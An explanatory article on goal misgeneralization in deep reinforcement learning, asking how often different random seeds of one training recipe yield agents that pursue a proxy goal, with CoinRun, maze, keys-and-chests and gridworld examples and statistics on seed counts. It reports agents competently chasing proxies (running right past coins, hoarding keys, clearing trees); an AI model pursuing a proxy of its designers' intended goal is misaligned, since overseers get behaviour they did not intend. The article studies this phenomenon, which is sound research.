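# How often different random seeds learn a proxy goal in reinforcement learning experiments

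## What is a proxy goal, and what does a random seed change?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. The designer assigns a number, the *reward*, to certain events, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. The designer usually sets the reward to match an intended goal. But an agent can also earn the reward by pursuing a different goal, called a *proxy goal*, as long as the two goals coincide in training. The difference becomes visible only in situations where the two goals require different actions.

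Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of neural-network agents learning a proxy goal. They took their term for this, "goal misgeneralization", from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds examples from other kinds of system. Both groups mainly wanted to show that it can happen. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display it, which leaves open how likely it is in practice. One way to test how reliably it happens is to repeat the same training, changing only the random numbers, and check whether the second agent learns the same goal as the first.

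### A coin at the right-hand end

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented it as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games. In each *level*, or particular layout of the game, the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. An algorithm builds the levels instead of a human designer, which is called *procedural generation*. It varies the platform sections, crates and obstacles, and can produce a practically endless supply of levels. The agent sees the game as a 64 by 64 pixel image, with no labels to identify the coin or the goal.

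Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on a version of the game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the *episode*, a single attempt at a level. An agent that seeks the coin therefore collects the same reward in every training level as one that simply heads right. New levels from the same generator would not distinguish the two agents, because the coin would still be on the right. Distinguishing them requires an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses levels of a kind that training did not include. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot, their agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

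In this example, getting the coin is the intended goal and going right is the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to that of the true reward function in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there gives no signal against the proxy. In a *distinguishing level*, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. Other proxy-optimal policies may still do well by luck, as when an agent heading right bumps into the coin.

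α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing levels. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, α is 0. If the designer places the coin at random in one training level out of fifty, α is roughly 0.02.

### What the recipe fixes and what the seed changes

Most of these experiments use a training algorithm called PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of training, the agent plays for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the game at once, and the algorithm estimates whether things went better or worse than expected after each action. It then makes several passes over this record in small batches, raising the probability of the actions that went better and lowering that of the others. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to move any of these probabilities very far in one round.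 The next round uses new play from the updated policy. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent this way for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

Several parts of training are random. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start with random values. The levels that the agent plays are drawn at random. The policy gives only probabilities, and the agent samples each action from them. OpenAI explains in its guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* that the agent explores through this sampling, and that the policy typically becomes less random as training goes on, which may trap it in a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists).

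These chance differences can compound. PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, so two runs that differ slightly in the first round collect somewhat different experience in the second, and update on that. Luck early in training could therefore lead to a different goal, though this doesn't show that it often does.

A *random seed* is the number a computer uses to generate a run's random choices. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed changes the initial weights and the training levels. Everything else stays the same from run to run and makes up the *recipe*: the environment, the reward, the network, the algorithm with its settings, and the length of training. Even a small change to any of these, such as a new value of α or a different background behind the maze, makes a new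 recipe. Because the seed changes the weights and levels together, comparing two seeds isn't enough to tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

Each Procgen level has its own seed, separate from the seed for the training run. The level seed determines the look and layout of a single level, as *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes. A training run with one seed may include thousands of levels, each with its own level seed. The training run's seed is the one that affects which goal the agent learns.

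### A correct reward that leaves the goal open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem *underspecified* when many distinct solutions solve it equally well, as with the equation x + y = 10. In machine learning, the solutions are trained networks that score equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. A training procedure that is sensitive only to that score will return an arbitrary one of the good networks. When α is 0, a network that learns "get the coin" and one that learns "go right" are equally good solutions in this sense.

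D'Amour and colleagues studied image recognition, medical prediction and language processing rather than agents in games, but their method also applies to them. They trained the same model several times, varying the seed or some equally arbitrary choice. They found that versions with matching ordinary scores behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe what a model relies on. They contrast this with a structural conflict, where the training data favour the wrong solution. In that case, they argue, two identically trained models should show the same defect.

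Even if every seed yields an agent that runs right, the training levels may still have left the choice of goal open, and something else in the training setup may have determined it the same way each time. The usual explanation is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues explain their own results this way, arguing that the training levels do not determine what the reward is for, so goal misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the inductive biases happen to match what the designer meant.

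None of this makes the reward wrong. If the designer had rewarded distance travelled to the right, hoping that the agent would pick up coins, an agent that skipped the coin would still get the full reward, and the reward would be at fault. In the actual experiment, an agent that skips the coin gets nothing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward, under which the unintended behaviour scores highly, from misgeneralization, in which the agent scores poorly on the same reward that trained it. A designer who always puts the coin on the right can fairly be said to have specified the task badly in a wider sense, but the reward can stay as it is. The fix is to change the levels, or the biases of the network and the algorithm.

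An agent can choose consistently even when training leaves the choice open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, or one kind and then another. They then put pairs of objects in the maze, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which one it reached first. Training did not constrain these choices, but each agent had something close to a consistent ranking. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. However, each of the 108 agents behind that figure was trained on a different sequence, so the result cannot show whether a second seed on the same sequence would have produced the same ranking.

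### How one agent can turn out

Suppose a trained agent is placed in a level where the coin lies somewhere in the middle. If it gets the coin, it has learned the intended goal, or at least behaves as if it had. If it dodges every saw and enemy but runs to the right-hand wall regardless of the coin, it shows *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that it stays competent in new levels but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Pursues" describes only behaviour, and Shah and colleagues stress that their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or have anything like a desire.

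Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition with two requirements. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its path through the environment must, on average, be more probable under an "agent mixture" than under a "device mixture". The agent mixture averages over policies that each aim at some reward function, weighted by how plausible that reward function was beforehand. The device mixture averages in the same way over policies that respond to observations without aiming at anything. The definition works in a small gridworld, where they could compute both quantities. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful prior weights are hard to define, so for games like CoinRun researchers rely on watching what the agent does.

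Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could achieve the goal after a little extra tuning. For example, an agent might run right flawlessly but have to learn from scratch how to reach a coin on a high platform. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a capability problem under Shah and colleagues' definition.

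A plain *capability failure* is easier to recognise, because the agent gets stuck, dies or wanders instead of pursuing any goal competently. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrated this by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image. Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of a 3D world upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Because these agents also earn little reward, a low score alone does not show that an agent has learned a proxy.

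An agent can also learn a mixture of the intended goal and the proxy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where it earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward for touching monsters. Shields earned nothing but protected against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so "always prefer shields" did nearly as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less consistently than an agent following only the proxy would. An agent can therefore pick up a proxy even if it earns only nearly as much reward in training as the intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a different kind of mixture in several of their maze agents, which reached objects quickly but had no preference between the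 two available.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but no longer do so in the test. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents without this diversity, training them on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents appeared to make progress, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order. Such agents are not skilled enough to pursue a wrong goal. The second condition is necessary because an agent that succeeds in training must be pursuing something that earned reward there. Even when both conditions hold, an agent may not learn the proxy, and the conditions don't establish how likely it is to do so.

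### Coin flip or near-certainty

Any training recipe has some probability of producing an agent that pursues the proxy when it is run with a new seed. The *seed fraction*, the share of agents that pursue the proxy across many independent runs, estimates this probability. An average over test episodes measures something different. If a group of agents misses the coin in half of its episodes, this could be because half of the agents always miss it or because every agent misses it half the time.

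At one extreme, each seed is equally likely to learn the proxy goal or the intended one, so the fraction of seeds that learn the proxy goal is near one half. The argument from underspecification gives this some support, since D'Amour and colleagues report that pipelines differing only in their seed can learn different shortcuts. But an arbitrary choice between goals need not make them equally likely. At the other extreme, the training setup almost entirely determines which goal is learned, and the fraction is close to 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues lean toward this view. They say the outcome depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights, but they expect the biases typically to make one goal much more likely than the other.

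The early reports differ on whether the seed affects an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues write that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who rebuilt one of those experiments in a simpler maze, report that a new seed alone can change which object an agent prefers.

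## How is an agent's goal measured, and how many seeds does a fraction need?

Researchers classify each trained agent's goal by watching it in distinguishing levels, such as CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, and then count how many seeds learned a proxy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then gave them a choice between a red line, which matched the shape, and a yellow gem, which matched the colour. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels so that none had an easier test.

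### Two scores and a threshold

The *preference score* is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches a given object before the other one. For this to reflect a choice, the agent must be able to reach either object without crossing the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built mazes without dead ends. Langosco and colleagues used mazes with dead ends, but left out the episodes in which the agent could reach the gem only by crossing the line. The agent must also be able to see both objects. The original maze game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Taking the gem when the line is invisible doesn't show that the agent prefers the gem, so they redrew both objects to stay visible after shrinking.

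A preference score of 0.5 could come from a skilled agent that treats the two objects alike or from an agent that wanders until it hits one of them. A separate *capability score* distinguishes these cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the mean episode length, which is about 4 steps for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moves at random. They point out that the mean can mislead, because an agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest could average 200, although they rarely saw this happen. Brown and Young instead ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects and recorded whether the agent reached the first object, the second, or neither within 200 steps.

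CoinRun has only one object to collect, so Langosco and colleagues measured capability and preference in different levels. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck in levels like those used in training, and goal misgeneralization when it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level. The count of capability failures would not include a weakness that appears only when the coin has moved.

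Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks on why agents earned low reward in distinguishing levels. They confirmed that the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and scored them in the distinguishing levels under the proxy reward, which they never used in training. In a maze where the proxy is "go to the top-left corner", for example, the agent scored 1 the first time it stepped into that corner. An agent that does well on both checks but earns little true reward in distinguishing levels is competently pursuing the proxy. Their keys-and-chests game has no equally clean proxy reward, so they tracked how many keys the agent carried instead. Its distinguishing levels contain ten keys and three chests, and each chest uses up one key, so an agent carrying more than three keys has some it cannot use.

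Classifying an agent from these scores requires thresholds, such as a preference of at least 65% and a mean episode length below 20 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent by preference and episode length without applying any, so a seed fraction taken from their plots depends on which thresholds the reader chooses. The fraction also depends on whether the denominator includes agents that are not competent. If 60 of 100 agents competently pursue the proxy, 30 competently pursue the intended goal and 10 get stuck, the seed fraction for the proxy is 60% of all agents but 67% of competent ones.

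Some agents don't fit either class well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each of their corner-maze setups on 122 versions of a single maze, moving only the cheese that the agent was supposed to reach. Some agents had blind spots: they reached the cheese in many squares but failed when it was in certain others. How such an agent is classified depends on where the test levels put the cheese.

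### Accidental contact

To estimate how often an agent running right in CoinRun hits the coin by luck, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent reached an invisible coin, which it could not be seeking. This gives the rate of goal misgeneralization to expect from an agent that ignores the coin. Even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the measured rate was lower than this baseline. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on the agent's behaviour, but a rate over episodes cannot show whether that influence was weak in all levels or strong in a few.

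Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran the same kind of check in their maze, with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treat a score of 80% as full preference for an object. An agent that heads only for that object will still touch the other one first by accident in about a fifth of the levels.

By the same reasoning, an agent that fully prefers the other object should score about 20%. The useful scale then runs from 20% to 80%, with indifference at 50%, and a score of 65% is three quarters of the way up. These figures are approximate, since the 20% comes from testing a single agent. However, some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents avoided the other line, perhaps because they perceived it as a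 wall.

Measuring one agent precisely takes little compute. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error of a preference score (the typical size of its chance error) is at most 0.016, so an indifferent agent will hardly ever appear to have a full preference by chance. With 100 episodes, the standard error is at most 0.05, which is still small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8 in nearly every case.

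### The agents-and-devices test

These scores require the researcher to have already guessed the proxy. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require this guess, because it depends on whether the agent's path looks like the pursuit of any goal. The underlying test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their aims. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

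Orseau and colleagues turn the two kinds of explanation into probabilities. For an observed path τ, the test computes the two averages that Langosco and colleagues' definition compares, the agent mixture A and the device mixture D:

- A(τ) = Σ w(R) · P(τ | R), summed over the candidate goals R
- D(τ) = Σ v(d) · P(τ | d), summed over the candidate devices d

Here w and v are the prior weights, and P(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take this path. Orseau and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the system takes a best action for R with some fixed probability and a worse one otherwise, then averaging over all values of that probability. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D), by Bayes' rule.

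Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, where every accessible square was a candidate goal. The devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them and to their own last move. The researchers generated the paths with hand-written rules that imitate four kinds of policy. The first takes the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. The misgeneralizing one still goes to the usual place after the goal has moved. The robust one finds the goal wherever it is. The last has memorised a single route, so from a new starting square it moves at random until it reaches that route or has taken 50 steps. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a more probable path.

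| Kind of path | −log A | −log D | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies only the memorising policy as a device. The misgeneralizing and robust policies both count as agents, and they differ in the reward they earn. The same calculation can rank the candidate goals, since the probability of a goal given the path is proportional to w(R) · P(τ | R). In principle, this ranking could be used to sort seeds by goal. But these paths are clean examples written to fit the categories, so the check shows that the definition works as intended, not that it would work on the messier behaviour of a trained network.

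The method scales badly. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their gridworld, and for each one they had to work out the best action in every position before they could score a path. Their devices distinguished 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which already allows about 10^14 rules. They could sum over these with a short formula only because each situation contributes separately. A CoinRun agent sees an image of 12,288 colour values, so a table with a row for every possible image is infeasible. Langosco and colleagues mention another way to get P(τ | R), which is to train a fresh agent on each candidate goal and record its paths, but they call this intractable too. The test can also find only goals that are on the list, and a long list of odd goals can make almost any path look purposeful. In practice, researchers guess a few likely proxies and design levels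 where those proxies would lead to different behaviour. For example, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun passable to see whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right.

### Why an episode rate is not a seed fraction

Suppose ten agents trained with the same recipe each play 100 distinguishing levels, and together they choose the proxy in 500 of the 1,000 episodes, an episode rate of 50%. If each agent chose the proxy 50 times, another seed would probably also produce an agent with no preference between the goals. If five agents always chose the proxy and five never did, the next seed would be about equally likely to learn either goal. The rate would also be about 50% if seven agents chose the proxy 60% of the time and three chose it about 27% of the time, but a simple majority rule would class seven of the ten as proxy learners.

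Running more test episodes makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show how seeds differ unless the results are reported agent by agent. For example, Langosco and colleagues report that their maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 test episodes. This is a share of episodes, so it doesn't tell us what share of seeds produce agents that prefer the gem.

The sample size for a seed fraction is the number of training runs with the same recipe. Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once, but they argue that their many related sequences play a similar role to repeated seeds. Those sequences may be enough to establish broad trends, such as shape mattering more than colour.

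### How many seeds are enough

If a recipe produces a proxy learner with probability p, n independent seeds all learn the proxy with probability p^n. If all n seeds learn it, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p for which p^n = 0.025, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. That lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

| Seeds, all learning the proxy | Lower limit on the true fraction |
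|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 512 | 99% |

By this standard, six seeds that all learn the proxy are enough to rule out an even split, but five are not quite enough. Even with eight, more than a third of further seeds could learn something else. The limits are symmetric, so if none of five seeds learns the proxy, the true fraction could still be as high as 52%. Langosco and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, so this calculation can't be applied to their report of consistent behaviour.

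With few seeds, mixed results are even less informative. If four of eight agents learn the proxy, the exact interval runs from about 16% to 84%. With 50 out of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. Rare outcomes need the most runs. If one seed in a hundred learns an unusual goal, an experiment needs 299 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent.

Computing time explains much of the shortage of seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that a run in the original maze takes about 40 hours on a graphics processor, so 100 seeds would take about 4,000 hours. Their simplified maze cut this to about 40 minutes per run, or under 70 hours for 100 seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs were also short, at 40 minutes to just under two hours, but they divided their computing time among three games, several training methods and many values of α.

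### What the spread around a published mean can rule out

When a paper gives only an average over seeds, its error bars may still show whether the seeds could have split into two groups. Suppose each agent has a score between 0 and 1, and the mean is m. The square of a score in this range never exceeds the score, so the mean of the squares is at most m. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so it is at most m − m². The standard deviation between seeds is therefore at most √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches this limit only if every score is exactly 0 or 1.

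Papers often report the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √N for N seeds, so multiplying it by √N recovers the standard deviation. With eight seeds and a mean of 0.5, a split of four agents at 0 and four at 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error of about 0.18. If the paper instead reported a standard error of 0.02, the standard deviation would be about 0.06. Every seed would then have to be within about 0.15 of the mean, which rules out an all-or-nothing split.

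This works only if the error bar describes variation between seeds. A standard error calculated over pooled test episodes shrinks as episodes are added, however much the agents differ. The limit also has to allow for accidental contact, which can keep scores from reaching 0 or 1. If scores can only run from a to b and their mean is m, the largest possible standard deviation is √((m − a)(b − m)). In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, agents with full preferences score 0.2 or 0.8, so an even split between them has a standard deviation of 0.3. Comparing that with 0.5, the limit for scores from 0 to 1, would wrongly rule out an even split.

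A standard deviation near the limit means the seeds split, and one far below it means they did not. Values in between are ambiguous. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 could come from two groups of agents at 0.2 and 0.8, or from agents spread almost evenly over the whole range.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean over seeds with a band of one standard error on each side, which suits this test. They used eight seeds in the corner maze. Some of its test levels have no route to the cheese, so even a perfect agent averages less than 1, and they use the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the practical ceiling. If the mean is half that ceiling, a four–four split between cheese-seeking and corner-seeking seeds would put each edge of the band up to about 0.18 of the ceiling from the mean, or slightly less if corner-seeking agents sometimes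 reach the cheese by accident. In keys and chests, an agent can open up to three chests in a distinguishing level, so the mean and the band must both be divided by the ceiling before the comparison.

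## What do agents learn when training never separates the two goals?

The simplest recipes to study are those with α = 0. Standard CoinRun is one of them, because its levels always put the coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure whether an agent's skills carry over to new levels, and the coin's fixed position does not interfere with that measurement.

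### Three CoinRun experiments

Three groups have trained agents on the standard levels and then moved the coin. The first group, Langosco and colleagues, found that the agent generally ran past the moved coin. An earlier version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), reports that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, and plots the share of episodes in which it missed the coin.

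Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same game and reward but changed most of the training setup. They replaced PPO with V-MPO, another algorithm that learns from the current policy's own play. Their network had a memory that carried information from one step to the next, while Langosco and colleagues' network saw one image at a time. They also used almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent again typically ignored it and ran to the end.

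They then made the coin invisible in the test levels, and the average reward hardly changed. The agent was evidently collecting coins only because they were in its path as it moved right. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a slightly different result: their agent missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one. The coin may have had a weak influence on their agents and none on the other group's, but the two training setups differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

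In the third experiment, reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a "standard agent" with the same number of levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues. They tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, a simple player that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time.

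With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the agent's score is about 0.2 percentage points, so luck in the choice of test levels is unlikely to explain an advantage of 3.63 points. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the advantage comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, which takes it further through each level and past more coins. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

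That level is good evidence that the agent was not seeking the coin there. The comparison of percentages is weaker evidence, because the random player lacks both the trained agent's skill and any attraction to the coin. Skill and a slight preference for coins would both raise the agent's score, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Making the coin invisible avoids this problem, because the agent is then compared with itself at the same level of skill.

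A score of 59.13% also does not mean that the agent sought the coin in 59% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues trained a second agent with ACE, their own proprietary method, which inferred two candidate rewards from unlabelled images of the new levels. A human then chose between them. This agent turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, yet it got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's score is about 22% of the way from the random player's to the ACE agent's, and skill could account for some or all of its lead over the random player.

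### Heading for the wall, or just heading right

"Go right" can describe several goals that produce the same behavior in the standard levels. An agent could be trying to reach the wall next to the coin, or to keep moving right for as long as it can. When Langosco and colleagues tested an agent with a permeable end wall, it continued through the wall in all 114 cases, which fits the second goal and counts against the first.

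Two parts of the network in Langosco and colleagues' agent appeared to learn different goals. The *actor* outputs the probability of each action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The two share most of their layers. During training, the critic's estimate is the standard for judging whether an action went better or worse than expected, but it plays no direct part in choosing actions. The actor moved the agent through the permeable wall, but the critic's estimate peaked at the wall.

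A single training run had therefore produced two proxies. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall. Training could not have exposed the difference, because every successful episode ended at the coin, right beside the wall, and no level continued past the wall. The two halves may have learned different proxies because they have different jobs. The critic needs some visible sign that the end is near to predict an imminent reward. The actor only needs to produce the correct move, which in these levels is nearly always some form of "right".

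Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out in both training and test levels, while the coin, enemies and saws stood out only occasionally. They relied only on the size of the effect because its direction was hard to interpret. Saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. From the maps alone, they conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, and that the coin may still matter somewhat.

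A count of seeds that learn a proxy goal can miss differences in which proxy they learn. Suppose one seed produces an agent that stops at a permeable wall and another produces an agent that runs through it. In the usual test, with a solid wall and a coin in the middle, both miss the coin and finish at the right-hand end, so both count as proxy learners. Nearly all seeds could learn some goal other than the coin, yet differ a good deal in which goal they learn. The 114 cases can't show whether this happens, because they are test episodes and not separately trained agents.

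### Cheese in the corner

In the maze version of the experiment, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. Koch and colleagues modified the Procgen maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. They then tested the agent in the original game, which puts the cheese at a random spot. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner, as it had in training.

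Kruskal's algorithm generates these mazes without loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. An agent heading for the corner will pick up the cheese by accident if it lies on that route and miss it otherwise. This makes the maze a cleaner test than CoinRun, where a running and jumping agent can touch a coin in many ways. But Koch and colleagues describe the maze behaviour only in words and videos, so there is no rate to compare with CoinRun.

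A closely related network was less consistent about which goal it pursued. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. This training gave the agent some reason to look for the cheese, since it would often miss the cheese if it only went to the corner square. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where, at some square, the agent has to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

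Mini and colleagues asked whether the agent's choice was random or depended on the maze. They used logistic regression to predict the choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. The model predicted the choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. Even after they controlled for path length, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

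They also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) about halfway through the network tracked where the cheese was. Raising a single number in one of these channels often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the cheese. So a failure to detect the cheese does not explain why this agent walked past it. The same may not be true of the agent trained with the cheese fixed in one corner, which never needed to look for it.

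Whether this network counts as a proxy learner therefore depends on how close the cheese is to the agent's path in the test mazes. In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Giving each agent a single label to calculate the fraction of seeds that learn the proxy would hide this variation, and two seeds with different labels might differ only in how close the cheese has to be before the agent goes to it.

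### Keys and chests

In CoinRun and the corner maze, pursuing the proxy always achieves the intended goal during training. The keys-and-chests experiment, which Koch and colleagues adapted from another Procgen game, Heist, following a proposal by Matthew Barnett, works differently. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns the agent a reward, but collecting a key earns nothing.

Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reverse that ratio. In a training level with three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, one per key, so each key it picks up lets it earn one more reward. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. An agent whose only goal is to open chests should stop collecting keys once it has enough to open them all.

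The trained agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

An agent that valued only keys could collect them all, never open a chest and earn no reward. By the formal definition, every training level therefore distinguishes "collect keys" from "open chests", and training rules out the proxy alone. It does not rule out a combination of the two goals, in which keys are worth having even when there are no chests left to open. An agent that valued keys and chests equally would also behave in much the same way, as would one that had learned never to leave a key behind.

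The amount of reward lost through this behaviour also varies. Langosco and colleagues discount future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step in training, so a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of a chest by only about 5%. An agent that collects surplus keys and then opens every chest therefore loses very little, while the agent that gets distracted by its inventory loses the reward from every chest it has not yet opened. Langosco and colleagues report that average reward was much lower in the many-keys levels than in the training levels. A wrong goal may not explain the whole gap, because the scarcer object, keys or chests, limits how much reward an agent can get, and that limit may differ between the two sets of levels.

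This makes it harder than in CoinRun to define the fraction of seeds that learn the proxy goal. One would have to decide how many surplus keys, or how much lost reward, make an agent a key collector rather than a slightly wasteful chest opener. Koch and colleagues describe what their agent did without setting such a threshold.

### The gridworlds of Shah and colleagues

The apples-and-shields gridworld of Shah and colleagues is also an imperfect case of α at 0, because monsters were occasionally absent in training and the agent earned reward for the apples it ate. Training therefore contained the information needed to separate the two goals, but it came up too rarely, or the agent lost too little reward by ignoring it, to prevent the partial preference for shields seen in longer episodes.

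Their second gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns 1 for each tree it chops in a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. It learns continuously, without episodes or resets, so it has to live with the results of its earlier actions. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. If n trees remain, with n below 10, the chance of a new one at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

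The intended goal is to chop trees sustainably, leaving them alone when they are scarce, and the proxy is to chop as fast as possible. The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees standing and still about 9% with one, but only one in a million with none.

At first the agent acted at random and chopped so little that the grid usually held ten trees. At that stage, getting better at chopping always increased reward, so nothing in the agent's experience separated the two goals. As it improved, it kept chopping even when only a few trees were left and cleared most of the grids. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and later to chop freely only when at least seven were standing.

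In this experiment, the agent pursued the proxy for only part of training. Its own behaviour created a situation in which the two goals required different actions, and the algorithm could keep learning from that situation. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. The fraction of seeds classified as learning the proxy would be very different if researchers classified agents at the first peak of reward rather than after they had recovered.

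### How many agents stand behind these results

| Experiment | Agents trained with the same recipe | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Koch and colleagues | Several seeds, no count given | Episode rates |
| Corner maze, Koch and colleagues | Several seeds, no count given | Description and videos |
| Keys and chests, Koch and colleagues | Several seeds, no count given | Description and average reward |
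| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | 10 | Mean over seeds |
| Apples and shields, Shah and colleagues | 10, of which 8 evaluated | Mean over the 8 |
| Trees, Shah and colleagues | Several seeds, no count given | One run in detail |
| CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues | No count given | Episode rate |

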